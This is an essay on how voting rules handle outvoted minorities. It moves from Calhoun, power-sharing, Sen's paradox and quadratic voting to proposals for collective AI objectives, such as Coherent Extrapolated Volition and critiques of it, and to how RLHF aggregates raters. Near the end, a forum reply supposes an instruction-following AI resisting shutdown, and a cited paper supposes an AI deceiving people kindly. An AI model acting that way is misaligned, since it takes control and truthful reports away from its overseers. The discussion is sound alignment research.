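Calhoun expected critics to say that such a government would never get anything done. He replied that people compromise when they have to, as twelve jurors do when they must all agree on a verdict. He also noted that Poland had lasted for two centuries under a system that let any single member of parliament block its decisions. He paid less attention to how that system ended. Poland's neighbours divided the country among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and many historians think the veto had left it too weak to resist.

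Slavery was the interest Calhoun most wanted to protect. In 1828 he secretly wrote an argument that a state could refuse to apply a federal tariff, and South Carolina tried to do so in 1832. In 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". The free states had more people, and he wanted a constitution that let the slave states block their measures. One of his proposals was for two presidents, one from each section of the country, who would both have to approve every law.

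Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850. They were clearly an interest in Calhoun's sense, and no group in the country needed a veto more. Calhoun gave them none, and argued that liberty was a reward that some peoples had not earned. His argument about permanent majorities doesn't depend on his defence of slavery, and it describes the situation of enslaved people better than that of their owners. But someone has to decide which interests count and who may speak for them. A veto over outside interference also protects a group's leaders from outside objections to how they treat the people under them.

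### Power-sharing

Modern power-sharing tries to give vetoes to the groups that need them. In the late 1960s the Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries such as the Netherlands, which had stayed stable and democratic despite deep religious and social divisions. He found that the leaders of the main groups governed together and could veto measures that threatened their own group's vital interests. The groups divided public jobs and money in proportion to their size, and each ran some of its own affairs, such as schools.

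Northern Ireland has had a system of this kind since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions, including the budget, need cross-community support, which a measure can get in two ways:

- a majority of all members voting, including a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists;
- 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

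Thirty members can demand such a vote on other matters by signing a "petition of concern". The first minister and deputy first minister in practice come from opposite sides, and neither can hold office without the other.

A unionist majority can therefore no longer govern alone, as it did for fifty years. But one large party can stop the government from working. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, did so in January 2017, and Northern Ireland had no functioning government for three years. The Democratic Unionist Party did the same for two years from February 2022. Parties can also block individual laws with a petition of concern, which was supposed to protect one community from the other. In 2015 the Democratic Unionists used one to block same-sex marriage, although a narrow majority of the Assembly had voted for it. This affected gay couples in both communities.

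People who don't belong to either community have less protection. The Alliance Party, whose members register as "other", won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022, but their votes count towards neither group requirement. Bosnia's constitution, adopted after its war in the 1990s, goes further and reserves the three seats of the presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, complained that they could not stand for election, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. A group veto represents people well if they mostly agree with their group about what matters, but it may do little for a Serb who would rather vote as a tenant or a trade unionist.

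### Two readers and one book

A town can leave some matters out of the vote and let each person decide them alone, instead of giving people a veto over shared decisions. Few people think the council should vote on what the shopkeeper reads, for example. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto condition, the requirement that the group follow a preference everyone shares.

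In Sen's example, there is one copy of D.H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and at most one of two people, Prude and Lewd, will read it. They rank the possibilities like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it and perhaps enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it.

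Now suppose each of them may decide what he reads himself:

1. The only difference between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" is whether Prude reads a book. Prude should decide that, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
2. In the same way, Lewd should decide between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it", so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto condition it ranks higher.

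These rankings form a cycle. If nobody reads the book, Lewd doesn't get to decide what he reads. If Prude reads it, the same is true of Prude. If Lewd reads it, both would prefer another outcome. Sen proved that no rule can give even two people the final say over one pair of options each, satisfy the Pareto condition, and find a best option whatever people's preferences are.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can give up their rights. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude promised to read it, and both would be happier. Sen answered that somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just staring at the page, which would be a worse intrusion than the one they began with. He also thought either of them might refuse such an agreement on principle, even if he preferred its result.

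Sen preferred to limit the Pareto condition. Both men want Prude to be the one who reads the book, but each wants it partly because of its effect on the other. Lewd might admit he would enjoy Prude's discomfort but still think this shouldn't count when they decide what Prude should read. If he doesn't want his preference to count, there is no unanimous preference for society to respect.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to treating rights as a way of ranking outcomes. He argued that people exercise their rights first, and society chooses only among the options that remain. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd picks it up, so there is nothing left to vote on and no cycle. This seems to be the better account of what a right is. But the conflict remains, because Lewd ends up reading the book when both men would rather Prude read it.

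Private decisions represent people more completely than any vote can, because a person who decides for herself can't be outvoted. But a decision about the road isn't private in the way that choosing a book is. The shopkeeper might say that access to her shop is her own business, and the parent might say the same about the children's safety. If the town has to decide where one resident's private sphere ends and another's begins, it also needs a rule for making that decision.

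### Ten seats for 100 voters

It is easier to give the outvoted a share when a group has several decisions to make. Suppose the neighbouring town's 100 residents are electing a council of ten. They use approval voting, in which each voter may approve any number of candidates, and the ten candidates with the most approvals win. A bloc of 60 voters approves the same ten candidates, and a bloc of 40 approves ten others. The first bloc's candidates get 60 approvals each and the second's get 40, so the first bloc's candidates win all ten seats.

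*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2017), by the computer scientist Haris Aziz and colleagues, defines conditions that rule this out. If n voters are filling k seats, an equal share of the voters for each seat is n/k, which here is 10. *Justified representation* requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves someone who wins a seat. The 40 are more than 10 and approve the same ten candidates, but none of them approves anyone on the council, so the result fails this condition.

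This condition is fairly weak, because one seat for the 40 and nine for the 60 would satisfy it. *Extended justified representation* takes the size of the group into account. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ or more candidates, at least one of those voters must approve at least ℓ of the winners. The 40 voters are 4 × 10 and agree on more than four candidates, so at least one of them must approve at least four winners. Since all 40 approve the same candidates, their bloc gets at least four seats. By the same calculation, the 60 get at least six, so the council must split six to four.

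The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele described a rule in 1895 that meets this condition. Each voter gives a possible council one point for the first member she approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on, and the council with the most points wins. When the seats are split six to four, giving the larger bloc a seventh seat would add 60/7, or about 8.6 points, and lose 40/4, or 10 points. Giving the smaller bloc a fifth seat would add 8 points and lose 10, so neither change raises the total.

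Some towns use a related method, the *method of equal shares*, to decide how to spend money. It gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. If 100 residents have £100,000 to allocate, 40 who agree with one another control £40,000. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used the method in 2023 to choose local projects.

Here a person is represented if people who agree with her get a share of the seats or money that matches their numbers. People who agree with few others may get nothing. If the 40 split into eight groups of five, each with its own favourite candidates, the condition does not guarantee them any seats. Even in a united group, it guarantees only that one member will approve of ℓ winners, and the others may approve of fewer if their ballots differ.

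Proportional seats also don't guarantee that a group will ever win a vote. The council still has to vote on the road, and six members can outvote four every time. Mill, who campaigned for proportional representation, accepted this. He wrote that a minority must give way when an assembly decides, but it should be there to argue its case and might persuade somebody.

A group that makes many decisions can instead share out the decisions. In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner studied what he called *perpetual voting*, in which people who have lost recent votes gain weight in later ones. If the town makes ten equally important decisions, a steady bloc of 40 could get its way on about four of them. Perpetual voting works less well when the decisions differ greatly in importance, because the bloc might win the votes on park benches and bus shelters but lose the vote on the road.

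### Drawing one ballot

If the town drew one ballot at random and followed it, the 49 people who want the road open would have a 49% chance of getting their way. If the same 49 were in the minority on ten separate questions, they would lose all ten under majority rule. Under a random ballot they would win about five on average, and their chance of losing all ten would be 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

A random ballot gives people no reason to vote insincerely. Someone's ballot matters only if the town draws it, and then it settles the question alone, so she should write down what she really wants. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, drawing a ballot is essentially the only method that always encourages honest rankings and never picks an option when everybody prefers another. (The method may give some voters' ballots a better chance than others'.)

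In this case, representing a person means giving her an equal chance to decide for everyone, even if she wants something terrible. If one of 100 residents wants to poison the town's pigeons, regardless of what else the poison kills, he has a 1% chance of getting his way in any one vote. If the town votes on his proposal 100 times, the chance that he wins at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The town could protect itself by allowing only options that at least ten people support, or by banning some options, though it would then need another rule to decide what to ban.

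Random ballots also disappoint more people than majority rule does when opinion is lopsided. If 90 residents want one thing and 10 want another, majority rule satisfies 90, while drawing a ballot satisfies 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 on average. The method also doesn't favour compromises, so Sunday closing would have just a 25% chance in the neighbouring town.

The method seems better suited to electing a large assembly. The legal scholar Akhil Amar proposed in 1984 that each district choose its legislator by drawing one ballot at random. With several hundred districts, a party with a third of the votes would usually win about a third of the seats. The legislators would then debate and vote as usual, so a lone extremist would have only one vote.

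### Paying for votes

None of these rules lets the shopkeeper show that the road matters much more to her than to the parent. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has done most to promote, is meant to allow this by letting people buy votes, each costing more than the last. In its original form, v votes cost v² pounds, so one vote costs £1, two cost £4 and ten cost £100. The town gives the money back to residents in equal shares. A decision represents people if it counts their wishes in proportion to what they would give up to get them.

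Take 51 people who value the closure at £1 each and 49 who value stopping it at £10 each. To keep the numbers simple, let them buy fractions of a vote, and suppose they all think that each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. An extra vote is then worth £0.10 to each of the 51 and £1 to each of the 49. Someone who already has v votes pays for more at a rate of 2v pounds per vote, and stops when that equals what a vote is worth to her:

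| | Value of an extra vote | Votes bought | Price paid | Votes for the whole side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 51 | £0.10 | 0.05 | £0.0025 | 2.55 |
| Each of the 49 | £1.00 | 0.5 | £0.25 | **24.5** |

The road stays open. Each of the 49 cares ten times as much and buys ten times as many votes, so the vote totals are proportional to the money at stake, £51 and £490. Like Harsanyi's sum, the result depends on how strongly people feel, but here that is measured in money. The price of each extra vote has to rise for this to work. If every vote cost the same, people who found one vote worth buying would usually want many more, and a few determined residents could buy most of the votes.

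One objection is that £10 means less to a rich person. If one of the 51 were rich enough to pay £500 for a quiet street, she could buy about 22 votes for £486 and get the road closed. That wouldn't show that the quiet street mattered more to her than the shop does to the shopkeeper.

Many versions therefore use credits instead of money. Everyone gets 100 credits, for example, and can cast ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four. This removes the advantage of wealth, but it also removes some of the information about how much each person has at stake, because someone with little to lose gets as many credits as someone who may lose her livelihood. If the road is the only question, the residents have nothing to save their credits for. All 100 residents cast ten votes each, and the road closes by 510 votes to 490.

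Groups that cooperate can buy votes more cheaply. Suppose the 51 agree to buy half a vote each for 25p. Their 25.5 votes beat the other side's 24.5, and each of them gets something worth £1 to her. The 49 could organise too, but then the result depends partly on which side organises better. For the same reason, one person pays £100 for ten votes, while ten friends, or one person with ten false names, can get ten votes for £10 by buying one under each name.

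In 2019 Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to decide which bills to fund first. Each member had 100 credits to spend on more than 100 bills, and a bill on equal pay came first. The method usefully made legislators choose, but the result was advisory, so they had little reason to spend credits strategically. David Quarfoot and colleagues, in *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), compared the method with ordinary survey questions. Many people chose the strongest available answers when they could rate their agreement freely, but gave more varied answers when their credits were limited. This is decent evidence that the method separates strong opinions from weak ones in a survey, but it doesn't show what would happen if the shopkeeper's business depended on the result and both sides had professionally run campaigns.

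### When there is only one road

The road can be open or closed, and 51 people want one while 49 want the other. Whatever rule the town uses, at least 49 of them will get what they voted against. Using the same values as before, but calling them points, the rules differ like this:

| Rule | People who don't get their way | Points they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 49 | 490 |
| Veto, or quadratic voting without collusion | 51 | 51 |
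| Random ballot, on average | about 50 | about 275 |

Proportional representation doesn't help here because there is only one seat. An equal share of the voters per seat is then all 100 of them, so justified representation protects only a group that includes everybody. People who care about how many voters are on each side have a reason to choose majority rule, while those who care about how strongly voters feel have a reason to choose one of the other rules if they trust the figures, though the losers have to accept the result either way.

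A town can sometimes avoid this by changing what it votes on. It can close the road on Sundays, pay the shopkeepers, or close this road and leave the next one open. These solutions are often better than any voting rule, but they require something that people can divide or exchange.

Northern Ireland's politicians couldn't divide the question of which country it should belong to. The Good Friday Agreement requires support from both communities for a budget, but a simple majority in a referendum would be enough for Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic, provided the Republic agreed. If the change had also needed a majority of unionists, they could have kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom however many other people voted to leave.

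## Building an AI that does what humanity wants

Researchers who expect AI systems to become far more capable than people worry that nobody could reverse the choice of what goal to give such a system. If one company chose the goal, it would be choosing for everyone. Some researchers have therefore proposed a *collective AI objective*, a goal computed from the preferences of many people, or even of everyone alive.

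### What an AI would extrapolate

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He didn't trust programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles for a superintelligent AI, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want.

In Yudkowsky's basic example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is still for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

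The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, and predict what people would want after four changes:

- *They knew more*, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *They thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- *They were more the people they wished they were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill a neighbour and says he is protecting others. Really he hates the neighbour, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
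- *They had grown up further together.* People form their views partly by dealing with one another, so the AI shouldn't model each of them alone in a padded cell.

This makes the AI a trustee in Burke's sense rather than a delegate. It recalls Rousseau, who told outvoted citizens that they were mistaken about their own will. Rousseau inferred the mistake from the vote count, whereas the AI would have to predict that a particular person would change her mind, and its prediction could be wrong. Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't treat one another this way. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. But he thought a machine that could grant any wish needed different precautions, because granting a dangerous wish exactly as stated might kill the person who made it.

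### What "coherent" requires

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how much a person contradicts himself, for example by complaining if he doesn't get a banana but not wanting it if he does. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

People's volitions are coherent where many of them agree strongly, are predictable and not muddled, and face no strong disagreement. This isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts, with 80% probability, that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason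 to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should visibly stop.

He gave no formula for any of this, and he had changed his mind about part of it before he published. He came to think that these rules might make the starting procedure too hard to change, because people would have to compromise even on how to replace the rules. The starting procedure was only meant for finding out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. This leaves unclear how large a disagreement the procedure could override in its first round. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the idea, has the AI act to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably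 want the same things.

Perhaps people's extrapolated wishes would have very little in common. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people's moralities rest on a shared human core, and describes them as products of particular cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to help people flourish, doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. If the wishes do have little in common, Yudkowsky's cautious first version would do very little, which is disappointing but fairly safe, while a version that lets a sufficiently strong winning side rewrite the rules could still do a great deal.

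### Why he left out a bill of rights

To show why the AI should consult everyone, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligent AI and asked what advice he would give them. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him, an atheist, to study the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other not to trust its present beliefs, to ask what it would think if it knew more, and to include the whole world. He concluded that he should take the same advice. This is a good argument against building one's own opinions into an AI, though it leaves open how to combine everyone else's.

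He considered an AI that gave each person their own wish, and rejected it as a starting point. He argued that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate domains could never rewrite the rules for how their domains interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated that mind separately might turn the infant into something else.

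The collective procedure could hurt minorities. Yudkowsky wrote that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility". He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He also thought that programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world, though he admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The most he would allow was an off switch, perhaps in the hands of a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

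### Extrapolating one person and extrapolating everyone

Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that this decision matters far more than it appears to. His post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fred wants things before anyone extrapolates him. If a procedure changes nothing, the result is still Fred, and if it distorts his wishes, he can object.
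2. A procedure that changes nothing about humanity leaves billions of people who disagree, which isn't one mind with one set of wants.
3. Getting one set of wants out of them takes a rule for settling disagreements.
4. People also disagree about how to settle disagreements.
5. So the designers have to choose a rule, and each rule creates a different "group" that wants different things. No group existed beforehand that could object to the choice.

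A vote on which rule to use may not fix step 4, because the result can depend on the rule used for that vote. In the neighbouring town, the same rankings led to full closure under plurality, an open road under a run-off, and Sunday closing in two-way votes. Suppose the residents vote on which of these rules to use, and each ranks the rules by the results they would give. The 40 who want full closure favour plurality, the 35 who want an open road favour the run-off, and the 25 who want Sunday closing favour two-way votes. Whichever rule they use for this vote then wins. If they vote by plurality, plurality wins with 40 votes. If they hold a run-off, the run-off wins by 60 to 40. If they hold two-way votes, two-way votes win by 60 to 40 and 65 to 35.

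Yudkowsky had noticed that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. Cederborg worries that some of these procedures lead to horrible outcomes without violating their own definitions.

The contrast in steps 1 and 2 is a little too sharp. Fred can be muddled, and what he ends up believing may depend on the order in which he learns things, so extrapolating him also involves choices. But Fred already has some way of making up his mind, while humanity has no common procedure for reaching judgements, which is why it did so badly on the tests for group agents.

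### A united 51%

Cederborg tests three rules on the optimistic assumption that the AI knows exactly what everyone wants and can do almost anything.

Suppose the AI must choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and 51% of people agree about everything. All else equal, they would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every other by 51 to 49, so the AI carries it out, even though the majority barely cares. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes doesn't help, because the majority's favourite lottery makes its preferred outcome certain.

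In ordinary politics, a majority that only slightly wanted to persecute the other 49% of the population would drop the idea, since it could start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove the risk and the effort. A first choice shared by a majority is the Condorcet winner by definition, even if the majority's members disagree about other things. 51% of humanity seems unlikely to share a first choice among all possible futures, but Cederborg suggests that extrapolation could make such blocs more common if many people value having the same values as the majority.

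### One person with one wish

An AI could account for how strongly people prefer things by adding up their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but it would first have to put different people's utilities on a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the most plausible way to give people equal say is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

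Cederborg objects that this would hand the world to the most single-minded person in it. Suppose a man called Bob gives one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. With N equally weighted options, the variance of Bob's utilities is

(1/N) × (1 − 1/N),

so their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is very close to 1/√N. Rescaling divides his utilities by this number, which makes the gap between his one good option and all the others about √N. Someone who gives half the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so her gap becomes 2. Cederborg doesn't give these figures, but they follow from the rule:

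| Number of options | Bob's stake | Opponents needed to match him |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10²² | 10¹¹ | 50 billion |

In the last row, Bob gets his way even if everyone else alive thinks his option is among the bad ones. The AI could easily have that many options, since it might consider every possible design for its own successor. Cederborg imagines designs in which each person's delegate gets between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. With only two people, that allows about 10⁴⁰ designs.

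This objection is strong against equal variance but weak against adding up utilities. If everyone's best option counts as 1 and everyone's worst as 0, Bob's stake is 1, the same as anyone else's. But when the worst thing an AI could do to someone is unimaginably bad, avoiding it takes up nearly all of her scale, leaving little for her ordinary preferences. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes an earlier search for a principled way to rescale utilities and acknowledges that, in a sense, the search failed.

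### Rewards for threatening harm

The majority in the first case had no reason to bargain, because it was certain to win. A later version of coherent extrapolated volition gives it a reason. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate on the assumption that if they don't agree, a randomly chosen person's wishes will prevail. Yudkowsky took the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had proposed a similar parliament to help one person weigh the moral theories she finds plausible.

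The 51% would back down immediately, because otherwise there would be a 49% chance that one of their intended victims decided. But now consider Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. Suppose there are 100 people, and the other 99 agree on a future worth 100 to each of them. Without an agreement, there is a 1% chance that Bill decides:

| Value to each of the others if Bill decides | Value to each without an agreement | Most that each would give up for an agreement |
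|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| −900 | 90 | 10 |
| −1,000,000 | −9,901 | 10,001 |

The worse Bill's intentions, the more the others will give up to keep him from insisting on them. If 0 stands for not existing, then in the last row they would accept an agreement that made their lives far worse than not existing. This problem rarely arises in Bostrom's parliament, because few people find two moral theories plausible when one values making things worse by the other's standards, but among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others.

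These figures depend on how bad outcomes can get. If nothing could be worse than −100, the others would get 98 without an agreement and would give up at most 2. So someone who thinks there is a limit to how much a person can lose will find Bill less frightening. But Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. In a note that a reader quotes under Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he says that the fallback gives people like Bill an "outsized and potentially fatal amount of power".

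One repair would let delegates propose only changes that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that the delegates would then have no options, because among billions of people every action hurts someone, and so does doing nothing. Whether this is right depends on the starting point, as it did with vetoes over closing the road. If the comparison is with a world where the AI does nothing, then doing nothing leaves nobody worse off. But it may be the only option that passes, in which case the AI wouldn't be worth building.

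### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg thinks the underlying fault in these rules is that they give the shopkeeper, who has no special influence over any AI project, almost no say in the AI's preferences about her, such as whether to help her, change her or hurt her. A clever AI that wanted to hurt her could probably get around most restrictions, so he argues that her best protection is a say in what it wants for her. He proposes that any safe design must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, though he doesn't consider this sufficient for safety.

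He also argues that no AI that does what a group wants can have this feature. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Everyone else would prefer him not to like it, and the AI can change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and agree that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle-cracking. Nobody has any views about autonomy or rights. If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what the group wants, but if it changes him, it has given him no meaningful influence over what it wants for him.

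The example proves that one can't guarantee both things. It doesn't show how often they conflict, because Cederborg had to remove everybody's concern for autonomy to produce a clear case. Most people probably do care whether others alter their minds against their will, and an AI that followed the group would take that into account. But then Dave's safety would depend on what other people happen to value, and an outvoted person usually wants more protection than that.

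### Cells and citizens

Cederborg compares groups with bodies to explain why a group's wishes might be bad for its members. Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and then have all his cells destroyed. If an AI did this, nobody would take the death of his cells as evidence that it had misunderstood him. A person and a cell are different kinds of thing, and he says a group and a person are too, so we shouldn't be surprised if doing what one wants is terrible for the other.

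This seems wrong in one important respect. Gregg's cells don't want anything, and nobody calculates his wishes from theirs. A collective AI objective is a function of what the members want, so its designers can give the members a protection that Gregg's cells lack, by choosing a function that satisfies the Pareto condition. The AI then couldn't choose a future without people if everyone preferred one with people in it.

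The Pareto condition is a weaker protection than it sounds, because it no longer requires the AI to leave the shopkeeper alone if even one person wants the AI to hurt her. It protects all the members together better than it protects any one of them. Cederborg's conclusion about Dave can therefore be right even if the analogy with cells is misleading.

### Leaving out spite

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi suggested leaving some preferences out of the sum, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based his utilitarianism on goodwill between people, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

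In two of Cederborg's cases, this removes the problem. Once the AI ignores the 51%'s wish to hurt the other 49%, it counts the 51% as indifferent, so leaving the 49% alone wins by 49 to 0. Bill no longer has anything to threaten people with. Leaving out spite also helps an AI that adds up utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If 80 people would each gain 0.3 from the suffering of 20 others, who would each lose 1, the gains of 24 exceed the losses of 20. Without the spiteful gains, the sum favours sparing the 20.

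Ignoring malicious preferences doesn't help against Bob, whose one wish needn't involve malice, or help Dave, whose neighbours may only dislike the noise. A broader rule could ignore every preference about how other people live, but it would also ignore the parent's wish to protect other people's children.

Spite is also hard to identify. A believer who wants heretics to suffer may think that justice requires it and take no pleasure in it. Many people want murderers to go to prison partly to deter others and partly for revenge. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would deal with spite without a separate rule, as it did with Fred's hatred, because most people wish to be better than they are. If it doesn't, the programmers have to define spite and write the kind of principle that Yudkowsky refused to write.

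### Which preferences are about her?

Giving each person influence over which preferences about her count avoids having to judge motives. For example, an AI might count a preference about the shopkeeper only if it expresses concern for her well-being or if she would approve of counting it. This would stop the AI from hurting her just because others wanted it to. Counting preferences that express concern is also risky, since Yudkowsky's warning examples include robots that keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

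Deciding what counts as a preference about her is harder. The parent's preference for closing the road doesn't mention the shopkeeper, but the closure could ruin her. If every preference that affects her counts as being about her, she and everyone else get influence over almost everything. The AI then needs a rule for settling conflicts between them, which was the original problem. If only preferences that mention her count, the AI can take her home to build a reservoir, as long as nobody's preference for the reservoir mentions her.

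Cederborg concedes that many cases are unclear, and he doesn't offer a finished design. His requirement seems most useful for changes to a person's own body or mind, as with Dave's knuckles, where it is fairly obvious who the preference is about. Such changes resemble the personal choices in Sen's example of two readers and one book, so the requirement can also conflict with preferences that everyone shares.

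Others would rule out some outcomes whatever people want. *Position* (2026), a paper on what to align AI with, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", so an AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. The paper proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs them. That wouldn't protect the shopkeeper much, because an AI could be honest and predictable while hurting her. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a blog post, comes closer to what she needs. It suggests a constitutional mechanism that would protect a minimum level of welfare for existing beings whose interests count morally, while leaving people free to keep developing their moral views.

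*Personal Universes* (2019) suggests giving people separate worlds instead of combining their goals into one. This would suit someone like Dave. It would help the parent less, because she wants to live in the same world as her actual children, who may want something else.

### The replies on the forum

In a reply to Cederborg, Seth Herd agreed that people should analyse possible goals for AI long before anyone uses them, but thought Cederborg had chosen the wrong ones. Herd expects developers to build an AI that follows instructions, because that is easier and because they would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. He wanted more people to study the problems with that approach. For instance, an AI whose first priority is to take new instructions might resist being switched off, since it couldn't receive any more.

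Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI might only postpone the question. Its owners could later use it to build an AI that acts on humanity's behalf, and the Arbital description of Yudkowsky's proposal already expects a more limited AI to come first. The owners might have little time to think, for example if they feared losing power to a new political movement. They also couldn't ask the first AI which rule to use, because it would have no correct answer to find unless someone had already told it how to settle disagreements between people. He made the same point about asking one wise, extrapolated person to choose. She wouldn't be solving a technical problem, however intelligent she was, and a valid choice could still be terrible for the shopkeeper.

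Herd is probably right about which kind of AI is more likely, at least at first. That is a good reason to work on that kind, but it doesn't answer Cederborg's objections to the rules he examined.

Another commenter took Cederborg's point further, arguing that the AI really follows the designer's values. Anyone who combines the values of thousands of people has to make value judgements about how to resolve their disagreements, so "the nominal society is just a society of you". This exaggerates, because whoever gave the town majority rule didn't decide whether the road would close. Two more votes the other way would have kept it open. But the comment is nearly true of a designer who already knows what everyone wants. In the neighbouring town, such a designer could get any of the three results by choosing the right rule.

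Some of the difficulty remains for an AI that follows instructions, because somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows when they conflict. Companies also already train AI systems partly on feedback from many people who disagree with each other.

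## How language models combine conflicting human judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not very good at answering questions, so companies train it further on people's opinions of its answers. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
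2. A paid rater says which answer is better. Many raters do this for many questions.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

In step 3, engineers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

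1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. When 60 of 100 raters choose A, the scores fit those choices best if A's is higher by about 0.41.

Nobody decides how to treat the other 40 raters, because the formula assumes that all 100 share one set of scores and sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer by chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, where the 40 have probably made a mistake. But on a moral question they may have chosen B because they think A is wrong, and the formula is then settling a dispute rather than correcting mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab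 and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose scores best explain everyone's choices.

Step 4 can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. In a simplified version of the theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its earlier probability times e^(k × score), where the engineers set k. Take two answers that the model used to give equally often, and raters who prefer A by 51 to 49, so that A's score is higher by 0.04:

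| k | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 98% |

The raters' opinions are the same in all three rows. When k is 100, someone who agrees with the 49 will hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

### A voting rule that nobody chose

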